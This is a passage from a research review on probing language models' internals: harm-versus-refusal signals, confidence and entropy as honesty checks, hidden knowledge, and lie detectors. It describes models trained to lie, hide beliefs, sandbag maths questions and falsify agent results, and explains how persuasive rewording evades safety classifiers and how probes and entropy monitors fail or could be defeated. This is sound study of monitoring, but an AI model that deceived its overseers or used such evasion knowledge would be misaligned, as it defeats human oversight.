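Mishra and colleagues found a better way to separate harm from refusal, using requests that one model refuses and another answers. Let π(A,B) be the AUROC with which model A's internal harm score identifies A's own refusals among the requests on which A and B disagree. Their statistic is

Π = π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1

If the score depended only on the text of the request, both models would rank the requests the same way. Because B refused exactly the requests that A answered, a score that identified A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 would identify B's with an AUROC of 0.3, and Π would be 0. If each model's score followed its own decisions, both AUROCs would exceed 0.5. Values of 0.75 and 0.70, for example, would give a Π of 0.45.

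They applied this to 15 open models and to Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' harm detector, which compares a hidden state with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token, so the harm score there is nearly independent of whether that particular model refuses. Π was 0.23 at the last template token and 0.45 for the first-token probability of eight refusal openings. These results support the separation by position on far more models than the original study tested.

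That independence doesn't make the score good at finding harm. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 requests that they or others had reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%.

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged (median) |
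|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| First-token refusal probability | 31.4% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 31.5% |
| Text classifier trained on the same data as the probe | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |

The text classifier had no access to the models' hidden states but did as well as the probe. The probe may therefore be detecting harm that is evident from the wording, rather than a further judgment by the model. This also weakens another of Zhao and colleagues' findings, that the harm signal barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, because a signal that mostly reflects wording would also survive such training.

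The probe had a clear advantage over the text classifier only when a persuasive argument surrounded the request. In that case its AUROC was 0.11 higher, and it was ahead in all 15 models. So the hidden states probably contain some information about harm that this classifier couldn't extract from the text.

The score at the last template token is more relevant to log-probabilities, because it flagged 12.5 percentage points more harmful requests than the refusal phrases did. Much of this gain came from refusals that were worded differently. Mishra and colleagues had counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a listed phrase. When they checked 135 replies to harmful requests that counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. But in a sample of 12 replies that Latent Guard flagged and the first-token score missed, three or four complied outright, including a fake news report of an imminent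 earthquake in Tokyo. In such cases, the hidden states showed a leaning towards refusal that did not appear in the phrase score or the reply.

An outsider might recover part of this leaning by examining more of the first token's log-probabilities, since the score used only eight openings. Latent Guard also averages over all layers, so some of the information it uses may never reach the output.

In each of three models, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed harmful requests got an answer and were missed by both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at both positions. *HARC* (2026) similarly reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the reply begins, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks mainly suppress refusal.

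### The patching experiment on OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson studied whether a model's refusal decision depends on any representation of harm it has, using four open models: OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The main experiment used OLMo-3, whose developer publishes versions from many stages of training.

Reblitz-Richardson built a "moral subspace" from three directions, each of which separates morally loaded texts from neutral ones in a different dataset. This subspace formed during pretraining and persisted through post-training with one rotation of about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was largely new, with a cosine of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the pretrained model.

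The experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral status, such as help with embezzling from an employer and help with keeping the employer's accounts honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied content from the hidden states for one request into the model's run on the other, then measured how far the hidden state just before the reply moved along two directions, one for refusal and one for moral judgment. The judgment direction is the difference between the average hidden states before approving and disapproving answers to moral questions.

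Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the copying to the k directions along which moral and neutral texts differ most, and calculated what fraction of the full effect remained:

R(k) = movement with k directions copied / movement with everything copied

| Directions copied (k) | R(k) for refusal | R(k) for moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

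Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying along a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, so the wider moral content seems to add little. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harm but depend little on the broader moral content that affects its judgments.

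The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. If the harm direction reproduces only a third of the effect on refusal, the other two-thirds come from something the experiment doesn't identify.

The difference between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. In a related comparison, the moral subspace accounted for 0.21 more of the effect on judgment than of the effect on refusal, but the 95% interval, from −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to determine whether the difference is real. The experiment also measured movement along internal directions rather than refusals in text, which OLMo-3 rarely produced for this kind of request. In a separate test with five levels of harmful intent, OLMo-3 refused about 17% of the worst requests.

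In OLMo-3, the refusal and judgment directions were not closely aligned just before the reply. Their cosine was 0.10, while 95% of unrelated pairs at that token had cosines below 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, but the result doesn't show that anything keeps the two directions apart. The hidden states at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and nearly 30% of random pairs in 15 dimensions would have a cosine below 0.10.

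The other result comes from removing the refusal direction, which lowered the refusal rate on one set of harmful and borderline requests from 0.25 to 0.00. Accuracy on 48 moral questions went from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one question. Removing the direction evidently stopped the refusals without much affecting the model's moral judgments.

Removing the same direction by a different method had a different effect. It raised the refusal rate on another set of 100 harmful requests from 0.62 to 0.78, with 33 new refusals and 17 new answers. Removing the judgment direction by this method raised the rate to 0.74, while removing random directions changed no decisions. Judgment and refusal may therefore be less separate in OLMo-3 than the first removal suggests.

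### Differences between model families

The other three models don't all follow OLMo-3.

| Model | Evidence | What refusal appears to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Patching, 42 pairs | Harm, and unidentified content outside the moral subspace |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching at layer 12 | Broad moral content |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Patching, 19 pairs | More than a single harm direction, but how much more is unclear |
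| GPT-OSS-20B | Correlation only | Harm |

In Llama, refusal and moral judgment are not separate. Moral content accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Removing the model's refusal direction lowered refusals only from 0.90 to 0.475, but lowered accuracy on the moral questions from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 0.75.

The contrast with OLMo-3 also depends on the layer. In the main experiment, at layer 16, OLMo-3's values were 0.24 for refusal and 0.66 for judgment. At layer 12, which Reblitz-Richardson used for the comparison with Llama, the gap was much smaller, with values of 0.43 and 0.53.

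Reblitz-Richardson counts only the OLMo-3 experiment as a causal test and treats the rest as a check on whether the pattern is consistent. The four models differ in size, training data and training method, so the results can't show why the models disagree. An outsider studying a closed model has no good reason to assume the model is more like OLMo-3 than like Llama.

### A positive control below the null

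A failed internal measurement can look like a finding. One of Reblitz-Richardson's tests measures how much of a direction's length lies within the moral subspace. A low value would normally suggest that the direction has little to do with morality.

The test included a positive control, a case in which the result should be high. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of each of the three known moral directions lay within the space spanned by the other two. Just before OLMo-3's reply, these values were between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null of 0.557 that a real effect should exceed. The null is the 95th percentile for random directions with the same pattern of variation as the hidden states.

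Even directions known to be moral would not have passed the test at that token, so a score of 0.3 for the refusal direction there would have been no evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality. The test failed there because the hidden states have only 14.7 effective dimensions. A random direction is expected to have a projection of about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto any three of them, which is about what the moral directions scored. In the body of the text, where hidden states vary in more ways, the same moral directions scored between 0.52 and 0.64 against a null of about 0.26, so the test worked.

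Harm probes need controls of this kind too, because a high score on familiar data shows little about what they detect. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. For the same model, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that average probe accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out test data to 0.65 on data from other sources. In Mishra and colleagues' study, every hidden-state detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of request, but the published version of Latent Guard scored only 0.54 to 0.71 on the reworded requests.

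*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) finds that a probe can rank broad categories of risk well but still block legitimate requests, or miss harmful ones, when both concern the same material. For example, a security researcher may need to inspect the same harmful instructions that an attacker wants to use.

A probe is trained on dataset labels, so it learns the dataset makers' view of harm, which may differ from any judgment the model uses. If a probe flags a request but the refusal log-odds are low, the model may have represented harm without acting on it, or the probe may be wrong.

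### Asking whether a request is harmful

The first words of a reply reflect the refusal decision because the model computes them from the hidden state at the last template token. The harm signal is most independent of refusal at the last instruction token, where the model is predicting a fixed piece of the template. So even if an interface returned the log-probabilities at that position, they needn't depend much on harm.

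An outsider can instead put a separate question to the model, such as "Is this request harmful?", and compare the log-probabilities of the two answers:

L = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

Like the refusal log-odds, L can distinguish between requests that get the same answer.

Llama Guard 3 labels a request "safe" or "unsafe", and Mishra and colleagues used the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities as its score. When harmful requests that it had flagged in plain form were wrapped in a persuasive argument, it flagged only 11% of them. Yet its AUROC fell by at most 0.03 under any kind of rewording. Persuasion had lowered the scores without much changing their order, so a lower threshold could have recovered many of the missed requests.

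This may help explain a conflict between two studies. On persuasion prompts for Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues reported 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Mishra and colleagues found that, in every model they tested, Llama Guard 3 ranked such prompts better than Latent Guard did, and a ranking doesn't depend on the threshold.

Llama Guard 3 is a separate model trained for this one task. Asking the model under study whether a request is harmful creates a further problem, because the question is a new prompt and starts a new computation. If a model answers a request but gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether it is harmful, it may have represented the harm both times or only when asked. The steering experiments offer some evidence of a link, since steering along a harm direction can change the answer to the harm question. But it changed only a third of replies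 in Qwen2.5 14B, and the result in Llama 3.1 8B didn't hold up.

The answer words can also bias the result. Zhao and colleagues' bomb example suggests that a leaning towards refusal can raise the probability of "no", which would make a harmful request look harmless. One possible correction is to ask a second question, "Is this request harmless?", and compare the two values of L. Suppose that the model's harm judgment contributes j and the leaning towards "no" subtracts a. Then

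L(harmful?) = j − a

L(harmless?) = −j − a

Half the difference between the two values is j. If the values are 1 and −5, for example, j is 3 and a is 2. This works only if the judgment and the bias affect both questions equally, which a researcher could check by trying other wordings. The researcher should also report the total probability of "yes" and "no", because L does not measure the chance that the model declines to answer.

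The available comparisons favour asking a model whether a request is harmful over probing hidden states. On the reworded requests, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.811 without further training, while the best probes at the last instruction token reached 0.809 after training on 4,000 labelled requests. When given a written definition of harm, Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, did better than both the hidden-state detectors and the models' own refusals. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing as finding that probes beat prompting only when they have enough labelled examples.

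Llama Guard 3 and Jev are separate models, so their results show how well a question detects harm, but not whether it reveals the judgment of the model that received the original request. Mishra and colleagues' disagreement test could help determine this, and outsiders could run it on closed models because it needs only a score and a reply from each model. If Π for L were near 0.45, the harm question would mostly be measuring the refusal decision again. If it were near 0, L would be barely related to each model's own refusals, and the researcher would then need to check whether L detects more than a text classifier does.

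## False answers: output confidence compared with hidden states

Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and assigns "Sydney" an output probability of 0.9. The model may have guessed the best-known city because it never learned the right answer. It may have learned that the capital is Canberra but failed to produce that name for this question. Or it may be following an instruction to mislead the user. A probability of 0.9 is consistent with all three explanations because it measures only how likely the model is to output "Sydney" after this prompt.

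Other prompts can help distinguish the explanations. If the model answers "Canberra" in a neutral conversation and "Sydney" only when it has a reason to deceive, it is probably lying. If it always answers "Sydney" but rates "Canberra" as more likely to be true when shown both, it has stored the fact but doesn't output it. If it neither answers "Canberra" nor rates it as more likely, it probably lacks the fact, although a better test might still find it.

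### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is true or false.

In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI measured the model's calibration on a set of multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, meaning the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than one percentage point to about seven.

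Post-training can produce a gap like this without destroying information. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature largely corrected this. Temperature doesn't change how the options within a question are ranked, so much of the miscalibration was a general sharpening of the probabilities.

No single correction seems to work for current models. Kim and Kang's experiment showed that the same answers can look underconfident after one prompt and overconfident after another. Toney-Wails and Wails tested cases where the right probabilities are known exactly. When they asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die, it answered "4" every time, with an average probability of 0.96 instead of the correct 0.17. Specifying a fair die lowered this only to 0.92. These probabilities evidently reflected the model's confidence about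 what to write, since a die roll involves no fact it could be confident about.

### Stated confidence and token entropy on unanswerable questions

Mason and Anand make the strongest claim for log-probabilities as a check on honesty. They asked four small instruction-tuned models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) 200 questions. Half had answers, including some odd but true facts, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The rest had none because they concerned invented people, fictional events, made-up citations or things nobody could know.

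The models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model family, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is still informative. Reversing the scores changes AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 into 0.64 to 0.72, so a supervisor who knew to distrust the most confident answers would have done only moderately worse than one with access to entropy. But the supervisor would need to know when to reverse the scores, because the inversion doesn't hold for all models.

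ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to state a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options at a stated 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Claude's right answers became steadily more common as its stated confidence rose. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Stated confidence can therefore be informative in one model and misleading in another from the same company.

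Mason and Anand's entropy figure of 0.757 also needs care, because they scored entropy on whether the question had an answer, not on whether the reply was false. Without any checking, 75.8% of the 800 replies were acceptable, meaning correct or suitably cautious, which leaves about 194 bad replies. Even if all of these were among the 400 replies to unanswerable questions, the other 206, or 52%, were acceptable, so more than half of the cases the detector got credit for flagging were not fabrications.

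The same numbers also cast doubt on their warning that honest refusals have the same entropy as confident correct answers. If that were true of all the acceptable replies to unanswerable questions, the detector would be guessing on at least 52% of its positive cases. Even a perfect ranking of the fabrications would then give an AUROC of only

0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 1 = 0.74

which is below the 0.757 they report. Some of the acceptable replies must have had higher entropy than ordinary answers, perhaps because there are many ways to explain that a syndrome doesn't exist.

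A more practical test measures how much a supervisor gains by checking the most suspicious replies and withdrawing the bad ones. The table shows the share of acceptable replies after checking. The random-check column is calculated from the 75.8% starting point, and the other columns are Mason and Anand's results.

| Share of replies checked | Random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy | Entropy, plus a lookup for citations |
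|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Entropy clearly helps. At the 10% level it raised the total by 5.9 points, so about 59% of the replies it picked out were bad, compared with 24% of all replies. It beat counting words by 2.5 to 3.9 points. Mason and Anand also tried five other models, with up to 671 billion parameters, through a commercial interface that returned only the top five log-probabilities. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

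Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations, with fabricated ones having lower entropy than real ones. They explain that a model can fluently invent something like "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires specific details. This explanation is plausible, but they give no AUROC for the reversal, and their question set has 25 prompts about fabricated citations with no matching group about real ones, so the size of the reversal is unknown. Their captions also conflict about the general pattern. One describes plausible fabrications as having high entropy, while another describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy than answers to knowable questions.

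### The argument that text alone is not enough

Mason and Anand argue that no supervisor who sees only text can reliably tell a grounded answer from a plausible fabrication. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B it doesn't, and an honest model abstains. Let π(r | q) be the probability that the model gives reply r to question q. Honesty with a margin of error ε requires

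π(the conclusion | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world A

π(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world B

If the model sees only the question, π is the same in both worlds. The two probabilities would then add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no model can satisfy both conditions.

A second theorem covers training when checking a fabricated reply would take more resources than the supervisor has, in either world. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training changes the model in the same way. The model therefore cannot learn to give the reply in world A and abstain in world B. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on.

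The proofs are correct, and Mason and Anand checked them in the proof language Lean. What matters is how much the assumptions cover.

The impossibility in the Yamamoto example applies to log-probabilities and entropy as well as text, because they are also functions of π and so are the same in both worlds if π is. Mason and Anand accept that getting around this theorem requires outside information, such as retrieved documents. The theorem assumes the model stays the same when the world changes, but a model's training data comes from the world. If Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, the model may have been trained on it, and then π differs between the worlds.

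The training theorem assumes that the supervisor's observations are identical, but they differed in Mason and Anand's own data. Fabrications tended to be longer, and reply length alone had an AUROC of 0.63. A supervisor also doesn't have to judge each reply in isolation. Someone who can't check whether Dr. Yamamoto exists can still reward abstention about other invented researchers whose non-existence is easy to confirm, and the model may generalise. The theorem covers one reply in two contexts and doesn't address generalisation. Mason and Anand themselves exclude offline training in which annotators have plenty of time.

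A supervisor can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This requires only the text, but it estimates the same distribution that log-probabilities measure directly. We can conclude only that when nobody can check a claim, neither a single fluent reply nor its log-probabilities prove the claim true.

### Changing entropy without changing answers

Mason and Anand prefer entropy to text because they think models can't easily fake entropy. They argue that under standard training, a model cannot adjust its entropy independently of its correctness. They leave open whether training aimed at deceiving the detector could make this possible.

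The link is looser than this even without such training. Stolfo and colleagues' work on entropy neurons shows that a model can rescale all its logits, which changes the entropy of its output but not its most likely token. If an update did this to a model that was inventing a surname, greedy decoding would still produce the same wrong surname.

Uniform rescaling lowers the entropy of true and false answers alike, so it would disrupt a fixed threshold more than a ranking. To defeat a ranking, training has to affect some kinds of reply more than others. Kim and Kim's fine-tuning did this for refusals. The direction of the entropy gap depended on whether a stock sentence was present, while the models kept refusing. Shen and colleagues rewarded low entropy directly. Neither experiment was designed to fool a detector.

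Pretraining ties probability to correctness, because the loss is high when a model gives the actual next token a very low probability. But a reward for a finished answer depends on a judge's rating and needn't penalise confidence in a wrong answer. If the judge can't recognise a fabrication, training can make the fabrication more likely and so lower the entropy of the model's output.

A prompt can break the link without any training. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to always answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly. The models gave the false answer more than 99% of the total probability they assigned to the two possible answers.

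### Knowledge that a model holds but does not produce

To find facts that a model fails to express, a researcher has to score answers it did not give. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the correct answer if it had not come up. A judge model marked each answer correct or incorrect.

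They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

K depends on how the answers are scored, so it can be used to compare scoring methods. Two methods use the model's probability of producing the answer, either as a whole or averaged per token. A third, P(True), uses the probability that the model calls the answer true. The fourth applies a linear probe to the model's hidden state after it has read the question and the answer.

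Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the scores for Gemma 2 9B with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
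| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually say "BMW", with a probability most people would read as fairly confident. But the probe ranked both correct answers highest. Someone who saw only the reply's probability would not know that the model could recognise a better answer.

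Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. This difference is relative, so if the output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every case, and it did especially well for Llama.

For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time, so sampling more would have found some of these answers, but probably not most of them. Choosing the sampled answer with the best probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

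The 40% gap overstates how much is hidden from an outsider. The probe was trained on labelled answers to a separate set of similar questions, while P(True) had no training. A classifier trained on several output-based scores together might have closed part of the gap. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but the experiment tested only three.

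The probe and P(True) also measure recognition, because both are applied after the model has read a proposed answer. Recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. The results show that the model's parameters contain enough information to tell the answers apart, which distinguishes this case from plain ignorance. They don't establish whether the hidden state held "Volvo Buses" just before the model wrote "BMW".

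An outsider can calculate P(True) by asking the model one extra question, as long as "True" and "False" both appear in the returned list of log-probabilities. Scoring an answer that the model would almost never write is harder because it requires an interface that returns log-probabilities for text the user supplies.

### Confident errors

The Volvo question is one case of a model being confidently wrong about something it can get right. Simhi and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happens across several models and datasets. They checked that a model knew an answer, then changed the prompt slightly and found errors made with high certainty. A detector that relies on low confidence misses these errors.

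Hidden states don't necessarily reveal false answers better than output confidence does. A probe can predict that an answer will be wrong simply because the question looks difficult, which is apparent from the question alone. Kazei tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that were given only the question and its category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting which of his 784 questions the model would answer correctly, a difference within the noise. On obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, the probe did slightly worse than the classifiers.

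In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, hidden states added 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions, and about 81% of the advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one dataset to another. A larger Qwen model showed no similar improvement, so size doesn't seem to be the reason. Kazei points out that Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. That might explain the result, though nobody has tested it by training a model with and without this stage.

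Gekhman and colleagues control for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. A probe that had learned only which questions are hard would give every answer to the Volvo question the same score. Their design therefore provides better evidence that hidden states contain the fact itself, while Kazei's is closer to what monitoring requires, which is a warning before the model replies.

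### Lies and follow-up questions

A false answer is a lie only if the model knows better. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, define lying as giving a false statement when there is an incentive to do so, despite knowing the truth "in a demonstrable sense". Their detector doesn't look at the log-probabilities of the lie. It waits until after the suspected lie and asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it. For each question i, the log-probability version takes the difference Lᵢ between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", just as a researcher could for the question "Is this request harmful?" A logistic regression then combines the values into one score,

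score = b + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₅₀L₅₀

with weights learned from examples of lying and honest conversations. The idea is that having just lied changes how a model answers other questions, even if each answer changes only a little. The detector can also use the plain yes or no answers, so it works on models that return no log-probabilities.

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the lie detector on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie about factual questions. It also worked on other models and on models fine-tuned to lie. It detected flattering falsehoods, as well as lies a model told while playing a salesperson with a goal that made lying useful.

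Asking directly about the lie can also help, even if the model rarely confesses. A co-author of the paper tried the question "Is the previous statement accurate?" and reported the result in a LessWrong post, *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*. Honest models answered "yes" 95% of the time and lying models 73% of the time. A "yes" is therefore only 1.3 times as likely from an honest model as from a lying one, although the post calls it strong evidence of honesty. A "no" is 5.4 times as likely from a lying model, and a detector that flagged every "no" would catch 27% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%.

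In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used linear probes on hidden states instead. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to deceive, the probe caught 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%.

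That figure was too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set its threshold from the scores of individual tokens, not from the average score of each response as the method specified. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

A probe that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies would still raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Among a million replies containing 1,000 lies, it would catch 732 lies and flag about 9,990 honest replies, so only 7% of its alarms would be right. The 1% rate also comes from ordinary instructions and replies, and honest replies in tense or unusual situations might set off the probe more often.

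### Both kinds of detector on the same lies

Cooney and colleagues ran the follow-up classifier, the Apollo probe and a new probe on the same data. For the new probe, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the hidden state at the token where the model answered yes or no. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

In one test, system prompts got models to give false answers to trivia questions they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Some prompts told the model to lie, and others used pressure or role-play. Across the open models tested, which had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing would score 0.5. All three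 detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One version believed the user was female but claimed not to know. Another deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. The table compares the medians for these trained lies with the medians for prompted lies on the same Qwen models, so the prompted figures differ slightly from the medians over all the open models.

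| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of follow-up answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Log-probabilities did as well as hidden states on prompted lies and worse on trained ones, where neither did well. If the detectors still flagged 1% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean catching 71% of lies, 0.65 would mean 31%, and 0.52 would mean 5%. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows it still ranked many lies above honest replies, but the threshold set using ordinary instructions no longer worked well for them. Finding a better threshold would require labelled examples of these lies, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

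Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an unaltered model to hide its belief about the user's gender, the follow-up classifier and the Apollo probe still performed close to chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it was prompted or trained. Fine-tuning probably did cause the drop for the "Did you lie?" probe, which reached 0.85 on the prompted version.

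A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Cooney and colleagues kept the same 50 follow-up questions but replaced the log-probabilities with hidden states from one layer. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the hidden-state version did worse on 17 of 20 models. The 50 log-probability differences may work better because they contain less irrelevant information. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers per question, so a classifier with limited training data can easily pick up irrelevant patterns.

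Other comparisons give conflicting results about which approach is better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes matched or beat text-only monitors in several studies but gave an automated auditor no measurable help in another. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of prompted and trained lies, found that both the follow-up classifier and the Apollo probe performed near chance in many settings.

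*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests fabrications, omissions and exaggerations separately, and treats fabrication as the easiest for a probe to detect because it directly contradicts a fact. A lie by omission may contain only true sentences, leaving no false answer whose log-probability one could measure.

In these comparisons, the researchers had prompted or trained the models to lie. *AgentDecept* (2026) is closer to the case that worries safety researchers because it studies agents that use tools under pressure. A probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. At a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore still have a poor detection rate at the strict thresholds needed to monitor millions of replies.

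That probe was applied to a different model from the one that did the falsifying. The agent was a Gemini model, and the experimenters replayed its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's hidden states. The signal must therefore have been in the transcripts, so it can't be evidence of what was going on inside Gemini. The result does suggest that an outsider can apply probes to a closed model's text without access to the model.

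### What lie probes respond to

A probe that separates lies from honest answers may be responding to something that usually accompanies honesty, such as the answer's likelihood. Post-training makes true answers more likely, so a probe could score well by detecting likelihood, which log-probabilities already measure.

von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which these cues point the wrong way. In one, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one. In another, a model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. They also used models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, true answers came from a normal assistant prompt and false ones from the character's prompt. They then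 put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away.

The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer more likely | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
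| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| The same statements with other topics, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

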